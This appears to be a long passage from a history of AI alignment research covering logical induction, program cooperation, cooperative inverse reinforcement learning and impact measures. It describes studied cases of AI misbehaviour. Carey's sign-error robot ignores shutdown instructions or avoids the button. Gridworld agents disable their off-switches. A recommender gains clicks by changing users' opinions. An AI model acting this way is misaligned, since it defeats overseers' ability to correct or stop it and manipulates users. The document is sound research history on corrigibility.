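Let heads be action 1, let winning be worth 1, and let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. For the first player, u(1) = h₂ and u(0) = 1 − h₂, so its program returns 1 with probability h₂. The second player's program returns 1 with probability 1 − h₁. If h₂ were greater than one half, the first player would always choose heads. The second player's program would then never return 1, so the second player would always choose tails, and h₂ would be 0. If h₂ were less than one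 half, the same reasoning would make it 1. So h₁ and h₂ must both be one half, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle therefore determines which one they play. The theorem doesn't explain why they should reach one equilibrium rather than another.

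### Closing the circle

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle to build a list of environments that contains its own best responses. The list consists of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate, including those with other players.

Some of these programs never produce an answer, so the probabilities of their outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle still has to answer queries about them. Querying it with successive values of p to find where its answer changes from 1 to 0 provides a way to assign the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that every program on the list gives a proper probability distribution.

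A Bayesian player's overall prediction is an average over the list, weighted by the player's beliefs. A program with the oracle can compute this average, so the average is itself on the list. The program can also play the best response to this prediction, because it can estimate the value of each action as closely as it likes and choose between two actions with a single query, as the agent above chose the $20. An environment that contains such a player is therefore on the list too, so each player gives some probability to what the others really do. The list also includes every computable strategy, such as tit-for-tat.

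Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor had stated in 2015, without proof, that programs with a reflective oracle could compute optimal strategies. Leike and colleagues proved this for the case of two actions. One step of their proof follows an argument that Leike and Hutter had used in a paper on the computability of AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the oracles to larger sets of actions.

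### When the players reach an equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies if the players know which game they are playing and know that the others are Bayesian, so they converge to an approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not apply if they also have to learn the game, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

Leike and colleagues showed this with matching pennies. Suppose the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, though the second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But if each player starts out almost certain that any departure from its current strategy will bring it zero reward forever, neither ever departs from it, so neither finds out that the belief is false. This belief is extreme, but the definition of a Bayesian player allows it.

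Leike had found a way around this problem elsewhere in his doctoral work. He, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter had studied Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The random choice sometimes leads the agent to try things that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. The four proved that such an agent eventually performs, on average, as well as if it had known its environment from the start.

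If every player uses Thompson sampling over the new list, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response approaches 1 for any margin ε. This holds in any computable environment with several players, whether rivals or partners.

The guarantee covers only situations that the players encounter. They may still have mistaken beliefs about what would happen if someone made an unexpected move, because nobody has made it. Players who know the environment and the others' strategies from the start can play optimally even after moves that never occur in practice, which game theorists call subgame perfection.

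### Computing the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and his co-authors proved that one such oracle is limit computable. This means that a program can keep revising its answers to every query and the answers will eventually converge on the right ones, though nobody can tell when an answer is close enough.

The program builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it chooses answers to the first k queries, each a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It checks them by running the programs in those queries for k steps and looking for contradictions. At stage k + 1, it makes only small changes to the earlier answers. If it can't find answers that pass the check, it goes back to an earlier stage and tries different ones. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program can return to any stage only finitely often. The earlier proof that reflective oracles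 exist guarantees that some sequence of choices passes the check at every stage.

The researchers suggested that this might lead to practical methods, but they described their solution as purely theoretical, and the proof gives no reason to expect the search to be fast.

For this result, MIRI contributed more to the methods than to the question, which came from game theory and from Hutter's 2009 list. Two MIRI researchers and Christiano at Berkeley had developed the oracles for a different purpose. They objected that game theory treats players as special objects, when in the real world players are no more fundamental than "rocks or clouds". They wanted agents that could treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment. ANU supplied the theory of AIXI and the theorem on Thompson sampling. The combined result became the last main chapter of Leike's dissertation, and the paper's author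 list documents the collaboration.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Real reasoners, unlike agents with a reflective oracle, have to act before they have finished thinking. This leaves them uncertain about facts they could in principle work out, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for that uncertainty. For example, most people have no idea whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. But the digit follows from the rules of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what it follows from. A perfectly Bayesian reasoner who was certain of those rules would therefore already be certain of the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had pointed out the problem by 1950, and philosophers including Ian Hacking worked on it afterwards.

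In 2012 Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, published a way to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a logical language. In July 2013 he took part in a MIRI workshop that worked on the same problem. One aim was for a reasoner to learn from examples. For instance, as it confirms that more and more even numbers are the sum of two primes, it should become more confident that all of them are.

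According to MIRI, the workshop's main result was a proof that becoming certain of every true statement of this kind can lead a reasoner to give probability zero to true statements of a more complicated kind. Those statements say that for every number there is another with some property. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Demski and Will Sawin, then at Princeton, published the result in 2013.

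### Prices for sentences

MIRI's best-known result of the period was *Logical Induction* (2016), which Scott Garrabrant, the former visitor from UCLA, wrote with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor after joining MIRI's staff. The paper proposed a standard for reasoning about mathematics with limited time. It treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30%, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents.

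Every day the reasoner publishes new prices, and a theorem prover adds to a growing list of proven sentences. The traders are computer programs that can place orders each day based on all the prices so far, including that day's. A trader's computing time can grow only as a polynomial in the number of days, so it gets more time to compute each day but can't, for example, check every possible proof.

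A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A value or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with what the theorem prover has proved so far. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market, and a reasoner that meets it is called a logical inductor.

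About one in ten sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" will be true, and we can assume that no efficient method predicts which ones when n is very large. If the market kept pricing these sentences at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each of a thousand of them for a total of $150. About a hundred would be true, so the trader would pay out about $100 and keep $50. It could then do the same with later digits. If it staked only part of its money at a time, and waited for the theorem prover to settle old bets before making new ones, it could never lose more than it started with, but its winnings would have no limit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could make money by buying instead. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits.

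Other traders don't need to know anything about the subject. If a sentence and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be guaranteed $1. Such traders push prices toward obeying the laws of probability. Prices also have to settle down, because a trader could profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high.

### Sentences about their own price

A market that covers all sentences also covers sentences about the market. One of them, "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", is the market's version of the sentence H from the reflection principle. Traders want to buy it when it costs less than 50 cents and to sell it otherwise. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no price at which the market could settle.

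Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it must do neither at some price in between. The sentence's price ends up very close to 50 cents, which matches H's probability of one half.

Continuity also makes logical inductors possible, because it lets the algorithm find, for any trader, prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them every day, and sets prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain. "Logical Induction" proves that this algorithm is computable and meets the criterion.

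### What the criterion gives and what it leaves out

The paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from good reasoning about mathematics. The algorithm was designed for only two of them, that a program can compute the probabilities and that no efficient bettor can exploit them. The paper proves that versions of ten others follow from these two. One is that a sentence that can't be proved or disproved from the axioms never ends up with a probability of 0 or 1. Deriving ten properties from two is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning.

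The algorithm doesn't meet the requirement that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as the examples pile up. Campbell-Moore had criticized the reflection principle for violating the closely related Gaifman condition. Sawin and Demski's result implies that no algorithm can meet this requirement along with the others, so the authors knew from the July 2013 workshop that they would have to give it up.

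The algorithm also takes an enormous amount of time to run, and nobody can compute in advance how long its prices will take to become good. "Logical Induction" calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compares it to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which also can't run on a real computer but had influenced practical methods.

The gap that mattered most to MIRI was in decision-making. An agent with a fixed program will take only one action, but to choose that action it has to ask what would happen if its program produced a different one. That is logically impossible, so the question is like asking in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A mathematician at the time could have given a sensible answer, and a logical inductor might also have sensible beliefs about such questions before a proof arrives, but "Logical Induction" could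 not guarantee it.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a shorter version of the work, without proofs, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They listed only the twelve desirable properties that the algorithm has, so readers of that list alone would get a more flattering picture. They did acknowledge that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

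### What came from outside MIRI

The long version of the paper credits its framework to Demski's 2012 paper. The condition that probabilities should be coherent came from the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964, and the idea of judging beliefs by whether a bettor could exploit them goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's argument that any solution would need to take computing time into account helped inspire the limit on traders. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had already used prediction markets to build a learning algorithm, and Garrabrant and colleagues described their results as an extension of that idea to every sentence of a formal language. They also cited Campbell-Moore's 2015 article, so by then academic work on self-reference was influencing MIRI, as well as MIRI's work influencing academics.

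MIRI supplied a reason to combine these pieces and people with time to do it. It wanted a theory of agents that reason about themselves and about programs they can't run to the end. Good and Hacking had asked how to handle uncertainty about logic long before MIRI existed. MIRI's particular contribution was to treat self-reference as a central requirement.

The researchers mostly moved from universities to MIRI. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and Demski were all there by November 2017, according to MIRI's workshop lists. Demski was still listed at USC a year earlier, so MIRI's researchers used his framework before he joined them. Benson-Tilsen's move is harder to date, because he gave MIRI as his affiliation in the September 2016 paper but was listed at UC Berkeley for a workshop that November. The lists don't show whether any of the three had finished a doctorate before moving.

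Ramana Kumar was at Cambridge when he attended both the Oxford workshop in November 2013 and a Berkeley workshop on self-reference, type theory and formal verification in April 2016. Type theory is the logic underlying many proof assistants, which are programs that help people write proofs and that check every step. MIRI described the goal of the 2016 workshop as studying "systems that model themselves", which is Löb's old problem in a form that a computer can check. MIRI's account lists Kumar among eight participants but doesn't credit any of them with a particular result, so it is evidence only of a shared interest.

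## 2016 to 2018: Hires at Berkeley and a MIRI researcher's move to Oxford

While Garrabrant and others were leaving universities for MIRI, Andrew Critch moved from MIRI to Berkeley. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in May 2013, attended a MIRI workshop that July, and then helped build up the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit he had co-founded to teach reasoning techniques. He later traded stocks in New York before becoming a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. CHAI then hired him as a research scientist, and he kept working on the game theory of programs that can read each other's code. In the fall of 2018 he co-taught a Berkeley course called Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence.

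Rohin Shah entered Berkeley's doctoral program to work on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software from a description of what it should do. According to Machine Ethics' *AI alignment with Rohin Shah*, he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was really important and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year. The profile doesn't name who convinced him, so his change of subject is not a documented case of influence from MIRI or LessWrong.

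CHAI listed Shah's advisers as Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. At CHAI he started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly roundup of recent work that had more than 1,600 subscribers by his sixth year. He now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that Yudkowsky's arguments persuaded him that misaligned goals were plausible, but not that they were extremely likely.

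### Cooperation with a limited search

At MIRI, Critch worked on the main practical weakness of FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. In theory, FairBot could search for a proof forever, which no computer can do. In the acknowledgements of *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, he wrote that Paul Christiano's belief that a result for bounded agents should exist had strongly influenced his decision to look for one.

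Two copies of a FairBot that gives up after checking every proof of up to k characters can cooperate with each other. Critch reported in 2016 that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got this wrong at first. Defection seems inevitable because each copy searches for a proof about the other until it reaches its limit.

Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem in which proofs have a maximum length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose we can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. He showed that p(k) is then provable for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, by a margin that depends on how efficiently the proof system can describe its own proofs.

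The proof follows Löb's, but with a limit on proof length. It uses a length g(k) that also grows faster than the logarithm but stays well below f(k), and defines ψ(k) as the sentence "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. Because checking a proof is mechanical, a somewhat longer proof can establish that the first one exists. Together they give a proof of p(k), which fits within f(k) characters if k is large.
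2. By assumption, a proof of p(k) that short makes p(k) true. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) holds. This is exactly what ψ(k) says, so the argument proves ψ(k) for all large k at once.
3. That general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to one particular k only requires writing out k, and a number as large as a billion has just 30 binary digits. Once k is large enough, ψ(k) therefore has a proof shorter than g(k).
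4. By step 2, p(k) follows.

For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies will find it and cooperate, so the assumption holds with f(k) = k. Two copies with a large enough limit therefore cooperate.

Critch extended this to any two programs that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, even if their code and proof-length limits differ. The only extra requirement is that each program search somewhat longer when its opponent's code is longer. His theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

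He also thought the result raised a problem for decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither answer can affect the other, so by causal reasoning alone, each program would do better to print "defect". But its opponent has already read its code, and if that code led to defection, the opponent would have found no proof of cooperation.

### From programs to institutions

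The work continued at CHAI with Michael Dennis, who was at UC Berkeley when he attended a MIRI workshop on agent foundations in March 2017. MIRI designed the weekend for people who had not worked with it extensively. The attendance list doesn't show where Dennis learned of bounded cooperation, and it may well have been from Critch at CHAI. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) was written for economists and policy researchers as well as logicians.

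Critch and colleagues compared two programs. The first, like FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The second cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of the second program defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous. This happens with unlimited proof searches and also with limited ones, if the limits are large enough. They also asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict what two copies of the first program would do. About 95% wrongly expected defection, even after discussing the question in small groups for five minutes.

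The first policy also rewards opponents for being easy to understand, because it doesn't cooperate with a cooperative program whose code is too complex to analyze within the limit.

The results also cover programs that cooperate only with some probability. Suppose each of two programs cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Both then cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q is 0.9.

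Critch and colleagues suggested that companies or governments might use the same reasoning. They drafted a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that have inspected each other's rules, culture and staff. Each institution will cooperate if it concludes that the other will. The affidavit contains a prediction that both will cooperate. Members of each institution read it, conclude that the other side will cooperate, and so cooperate themselves. The argument is circular, but Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments are valid.

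The affidavit is less well supported than the theorem. It needs a proof that refers to itself as a whole, and whether such a proof can replace the sentence ψ is the first of ten open problems in the paper. The institutions would also need information about each other's policies that is about as good as what a program gets by reading another's code. Critch and colleagues replied that players in an ordinary game already have to understand each other fairly well to settle on a Nash equilibrium, and might use that understanding to reveal commitments instead. That is plausible for two software systems but less so for two government ministries.

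Speed is another difficulty. Caspar Oesterheld had argued that programs could cooperate more efficiently by simulating each other than by searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues pointed out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two programs that both tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. But somebody would have to know that proof in advance, and Critch and colleagues left building such a program in a proof assistant as an open problem.

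*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead presented logics for an agent's beliefs that avoid the difficulty Löb's theorem creates. Whether agents with those beliefs would cooperate remained open.

Critch also included the subject in a research agenda. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) listed 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, including modeling the equilibria of programs that can read each other's code. Critch and Krueger knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed this risk at length. They wrote that much of the thinking about it was still informal and that sensational media coverage had put some academics off.

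### Two workshops

MIRI held its first workshop on machine learning and AI safety in Berkeley from 26 to 28 August 2016, and UC Berkeley announced CHAI the day after it ended. MIRI listed the workshop as its own event, but three of the eleven participants came from UC Berkeley. They were Christiano, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Daniel Filan, who later wrote his dissertation there.

One topic was impact measures, which penalize a system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Another was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The participants worked on a formal model of the law that would lead to "mild optimization", in which a system pursues its goal without pushing it to extremes. They also discussed how to judge explanations of a plan and how to learn environment models that people can interpret.

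Five interns from CHAI, including Alex Turner and Lawrence Chan, and seven from MIRI, including Evan Hubinger, met from 20 to 22 July 2018, along with one participant who had no affiliation. MIRI called the meeting the second workshop on approaches in AI alignment, and its stated aim was to discuss conceptual foundations and open problems. Critch had attended the first workshop, in November 2017, for UC Berkeley. MIRI did not credit anyone with a result in its account of the 2018 meeting, so the list of participants shows only that Turner and Hubinger spent a weekend at the same event.

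Hadfield-Menell's best-known idea can't have come from the August 2016 workshop, because he had already published it in June.

### A game about what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behavior, whereas the usual problem in a Markov decision process is to find the best behavior for a given reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turned this into a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, so the robot benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from helping it learn.

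A person in this game sometimes does better by acting differently than they would alone. Suppose Alice will make herself one drink, after which a robot will make her ten more. She values tea at 10 points, coffee at 9 and cocoa at 0, but the robot thinks it equally likely that she values cocoa at 9 and coffee at 0. There is only enough tea for one cup. If Alice makes tea, she gets 10 points, but the robot learns nothing, because she would have made tea either way. It then has to guess between coffee and cocoa, so its ten drinks are worth 45 points on average. If she makes coffee, she loses one point, but the robot learns her preference and makes ten coffees worth 90, giving her a total of 99 points rather than an average of 55.

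The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarized the general result that acting optimally in isolation is not optimal in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker can be thought of as a coordinator who gives Alice a rule for what to do under each possible preference. With three drinks, there are nine rules for two possible preferences and 59,049 for ten.

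Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the fact that the human already knows θ. In their larger problems, the human's best strategy included teaching, and the robot interpreted it as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considered the case without teaching. If an action is best under two different goals, as in the tea example, watching a person take it can't make the robot sure which goal the person has, however rational it assumes the person to be.

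MIRI and the forums seem to have played a small part in this work. The paper cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but also Russell's own earlier papers on learning rewards from behavior. The funders included CHAI and a US defense research program, as well as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had also paid for Critch's work on Löb's theorem.

### A robot with a sign error

Ryan Carey trained in medicine in Australia and bioinformatics in London before becoming an assistant research fellow at MIRI in 2016. He asked what a robot of this kind would do if its programmers had made a mistake. In 2015, Nate Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, had listed requirements for a "corrigible" system, one that lets people correct it. Such a system should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent them from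 pressing it or to press it itself, and ensure that any other agents it builds obey the button too.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell argued in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) that a robot uncertain about what a person wants has an incentive to let them switch it off, because the instruction to switch off tells it something about their preferences. Carey replied in "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2017) that this depends on the robot having a correct model of how preferences relate to rewards.

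He showed this with a small game. The human's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot's reward function is correct nine times in ten. Otherwise it contains a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

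A faulty robot always takes the risky action because it prefers that action whatever θ is, so telling it more about θ doesn't help. In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be −0.6.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't change this. After the risky action, the human can tell the robot to shut down, and shutting down is worth 0 points. The faulty robot reasons correctly from a false premise, so it still expects to gain at least 2 points by carrying on, and it ignores the instruction.

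Carey then made the robot shut down automatically when told to. The human can now recommend the safe action first and shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1 point, and a faulty one takes the risky action but then shuts down and earns 0, so the average score is 0.9. This fails if the robot can reach the same outcome without entering the state in which it accepts the instruction. The faulty robot then takes that route, and the average is negative again.

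The obvious fixes have their own problems. A large reward for shutting down also makes working robots shut down, so they produce nothing of value for the human. Armstrong had proposed giving the robot the reward it would have expected if it had not shut down. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward. If avoiding the button raises its reward even slightly, for example because the robot finds another use for its parts, it will avoid the button. If the robot is exactly indifferent, its choice is undefined. Telling it to break ties by deferring to the human would make it defer every time, leaving little point in giving it autonomy.

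Carey chose the numbers to make the game fail, so they are not evidence that real systems would have such errors. But the theorems he was answering assumed that the robot's beliefs about θ were correct given what it had seen, and one counterexample is enough to show that the guarantee does not hold without that assumption. He granted that a robot uncertain about everything that could matter would be safe, but he doubted that anyone could build one, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable and every shortcut could introduce a bug.

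He wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could check rigorously and that would work even if they had made large mistakes elsewhere. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the same framework, so he wasn't arguing that CHAI should abandon its game.

The paper is a well-documented case of a MIRI concern reaching CHAI. MIRI supported the research, and Carey thanked Soares for comments and checked whether the robot met the 2015 list of requirements. In 2018 Carey presented the work at a conference on AI, ethics and society and, according to his CV, at CHAI.

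### Incentives as arrows

Carey's route from MIRI to an Oxford doctorate took about three years. While working at MIRI, he was also a research intern at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and he then interned at OpenAI. FHI made him a research fellow in November 2018, and he began a doctorate in statistics under Robin Evans in 2020. By then he was working with Tom Everitt and Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eric Langlois of the University of Toronto on a more general way to find incentives like the faulty robot's.

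They used causal influence diagrams, in which boxes stand for variables and an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. One box is the agent's decision and another is its utility, the quantity it maximizes. Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and maximizes clicks.

The user's original opinions have an arrow to the system's model of the user, which has an arrow to the decision about which posts to show. The posts have one arrow to the user's later opinions and another to clicks. The later opinions also have an arrow to clicks, and the original opinions have an arrow to the later ones. So the posts can lead to clicks directly or by changing what the user thinks:

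posts → later opinions → clicks

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues called this possibility an instrumental control incentive. The test for it keeps the posts fixed but changes the user's opinions to what they would have been after different posts. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system benefits from its effect on opinions. For example, suppose the best strategy is to show a divisive post, which gets a click 30% of the time. If a user who had the opinions a neutral post would produce would click on that same divisive post only 20% of the time, part of the system's success comes from changing the user's mind.

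The theorem makes this easy to check. In a diagram with one decision, some choice of probabilities creates such an incentive on a variable if and only if one can follow arrows from the decision, through that variable, to the utility.

An earlier version of the theory, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), said that an agent had an incentive to intervene on a variable if there was a suitable path from that variable to the utility. The user's original opinions meet that condition, even though the system can't change what they were. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that this overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behavior, and required the decision to affect the variable.

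The diagram also suggests a fix. Engineers can reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. The diagram then has no arrow from the user's later opinions to the utility, so the system gains nothing by changing those opinions. It still has a reason to show posts the user would like. But the model has to predict what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. If its training data come from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, the incentive to change opinions can return.

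The same paper defined a response incentive, which exists on a variable if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. A safe system should have one on its shutdown button, but a response incentive can also be a reason for concern. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and race affects which school they attend. The most accurate predictions will then vary with race, even though race is not an input. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so using it would not improve the predictions. Removing the high school from the inputs removes the incentive on race. Researchers who studied discrimination could use this result without taking a view on shutdown buttons.

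Everitt and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits. The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and whoever draws them must already know the correct arrows. The theorems cover only one decision at a time, and diagrams are poor at representing causal relationships that change. They also wouldn't reveal a sign error like the one in Carey's game, because an arrow doesn't show whether an effect is good or bad.

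Carey wrote on his website that causal diagrams had helped with many of his analyses of AI safety, so he studied causality itself for his doctorate, including how the diagrams should represent unobserved variables. His profile at MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, now lists him as a research manager.

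## 2018 to 2022: Impact and power-seeking in a dissertation at Oregon State

Carey's faulty robot ignored attempts to correct it. Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, worried that correction could come too late. If a factory robot with a badly written reward function wrecks an expensive machine, fixing the reward function won't undo the damage.

Turner wrote regularly on the Alignment Forum, and he was a CHAI intern when he attended the July 2018 workshop in Berkeley. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he thanked his adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, for trusting him to follow his own research directions "even before their sense was apparent". The people he thanked for "friendship, ideas, and support" included Rohin Shah of CHAI, Abram Demski of MIRI and John Wentworth, another Alignment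 Forum author. His funding came from the university, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

His co-authors are better evidence of CHAI's part in the work than his internship is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli co-wrote his first paper on impact. Shah, Critch, Tadepalli and Logan Smith of Mississippi State University co-wrote his paper on power. Three of these five came from UC Berkeley.

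### A penalty for changing what the agent could do

An impact measure has to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. A penalty on every change could be at least as large for moving a box across the room as for wedging it into a corner for good. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had penalized agents for losing the ability to reach states of the world. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

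The designers give the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For each of these, Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could do by that function if it took action a in state s and did its best from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

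Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by Scale keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for crossing a room, and a crate stands in its way. One auxiliary function rewards having the crate in the middle of the room, and another rewards standing by the window. If the robot does nothing, it could still earn 10 points from either function, so Scale, the sum of the two values, is 20. Shoving the crate into a corner, where the robot can't get it out, lowers the first value to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the penalty is 10. With λ = 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 10/20, or about a third of a point. Walking around the crate changes neither value much, so the robot takes the longer route.

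In Turner's first experiments, the auxiliary functions assigned random numbers to states, so they did not need to refer to crates. He hoped that an agent that kept its ability to pursue random goals would also keep its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody had managed to specify it.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. If people will switch the robot off unless it interferes, disabling the switch makes it better able to achieve nearly any goal, since it can't pursue any goal while it is off.

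### Five small worlds and one large one

Turner tested the method in five gridworlds, small simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a crate blocks the short route to the goal. In the others, the agent might bump into a pacing human, disable its own off-switch, tamper with a vase on a conveyor belt or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent got 1 point for finishing its task and an unobserved penalty of 2 points for causing the side effect.

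With 30 random auxiliary functions, an AUP agent that looked several steps ahead achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. An ordinary reinforcement learner with no penalty failed in three, by pushing the crate into the corner, bumping into the human and disabling the off-switch.

Turner also changed the design one choice at a time to see which changes made it fail. An agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch. An agent that compared each outcome with the starting state also disabled its off-switch, and it blocked the pallet because the pallet's ordinary movement counted as a change. A third version compared each outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. It rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner's own version avoids this by comparing each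 action with doing nothing from that moment on.

That choice also has a drawback. On the interview podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Turner about an example from Krakovna. An agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door counts as an impact, and the penalty discourages it. Turner said he didn't know of a clean solution.

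SafeLife, a game based on John Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states, while the gridworlds had dozens. Its cells live or die depending on their neighbors, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it. The agent earns reward for building gray patterns or removing red ones. SafeLife measures side effects by the damage the agent does to green patterns, which earn it no reward.

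Turner and his co-authors used a single auxiliary function here. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over five million steps of training in the main setup, they compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has no penalty:

- On an easy building task, AUP caused 28% of PPO's damage and earned more reward.
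- On a building task where new cells appear at random, it caused 39% of the damage and earned 111% of the reward.
- On a cleaning task, it avoided only about a quarter of the damage, with similar reward.
- On a building task with more green patterns, where both trained for a million steps longer, it caused 63% of the damage and earned less.

An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, protected the green patterns better on two of the four tasks, but it earned less reward and usually earned none where cells appeared at random. The researchers also couldn't explain some of their results. Five auxiliary functions had been enough for good performance in the crate world, but a single function worked well in the far larger SafeLife, and using four or eight made things worse.

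### Correction at an unknown time

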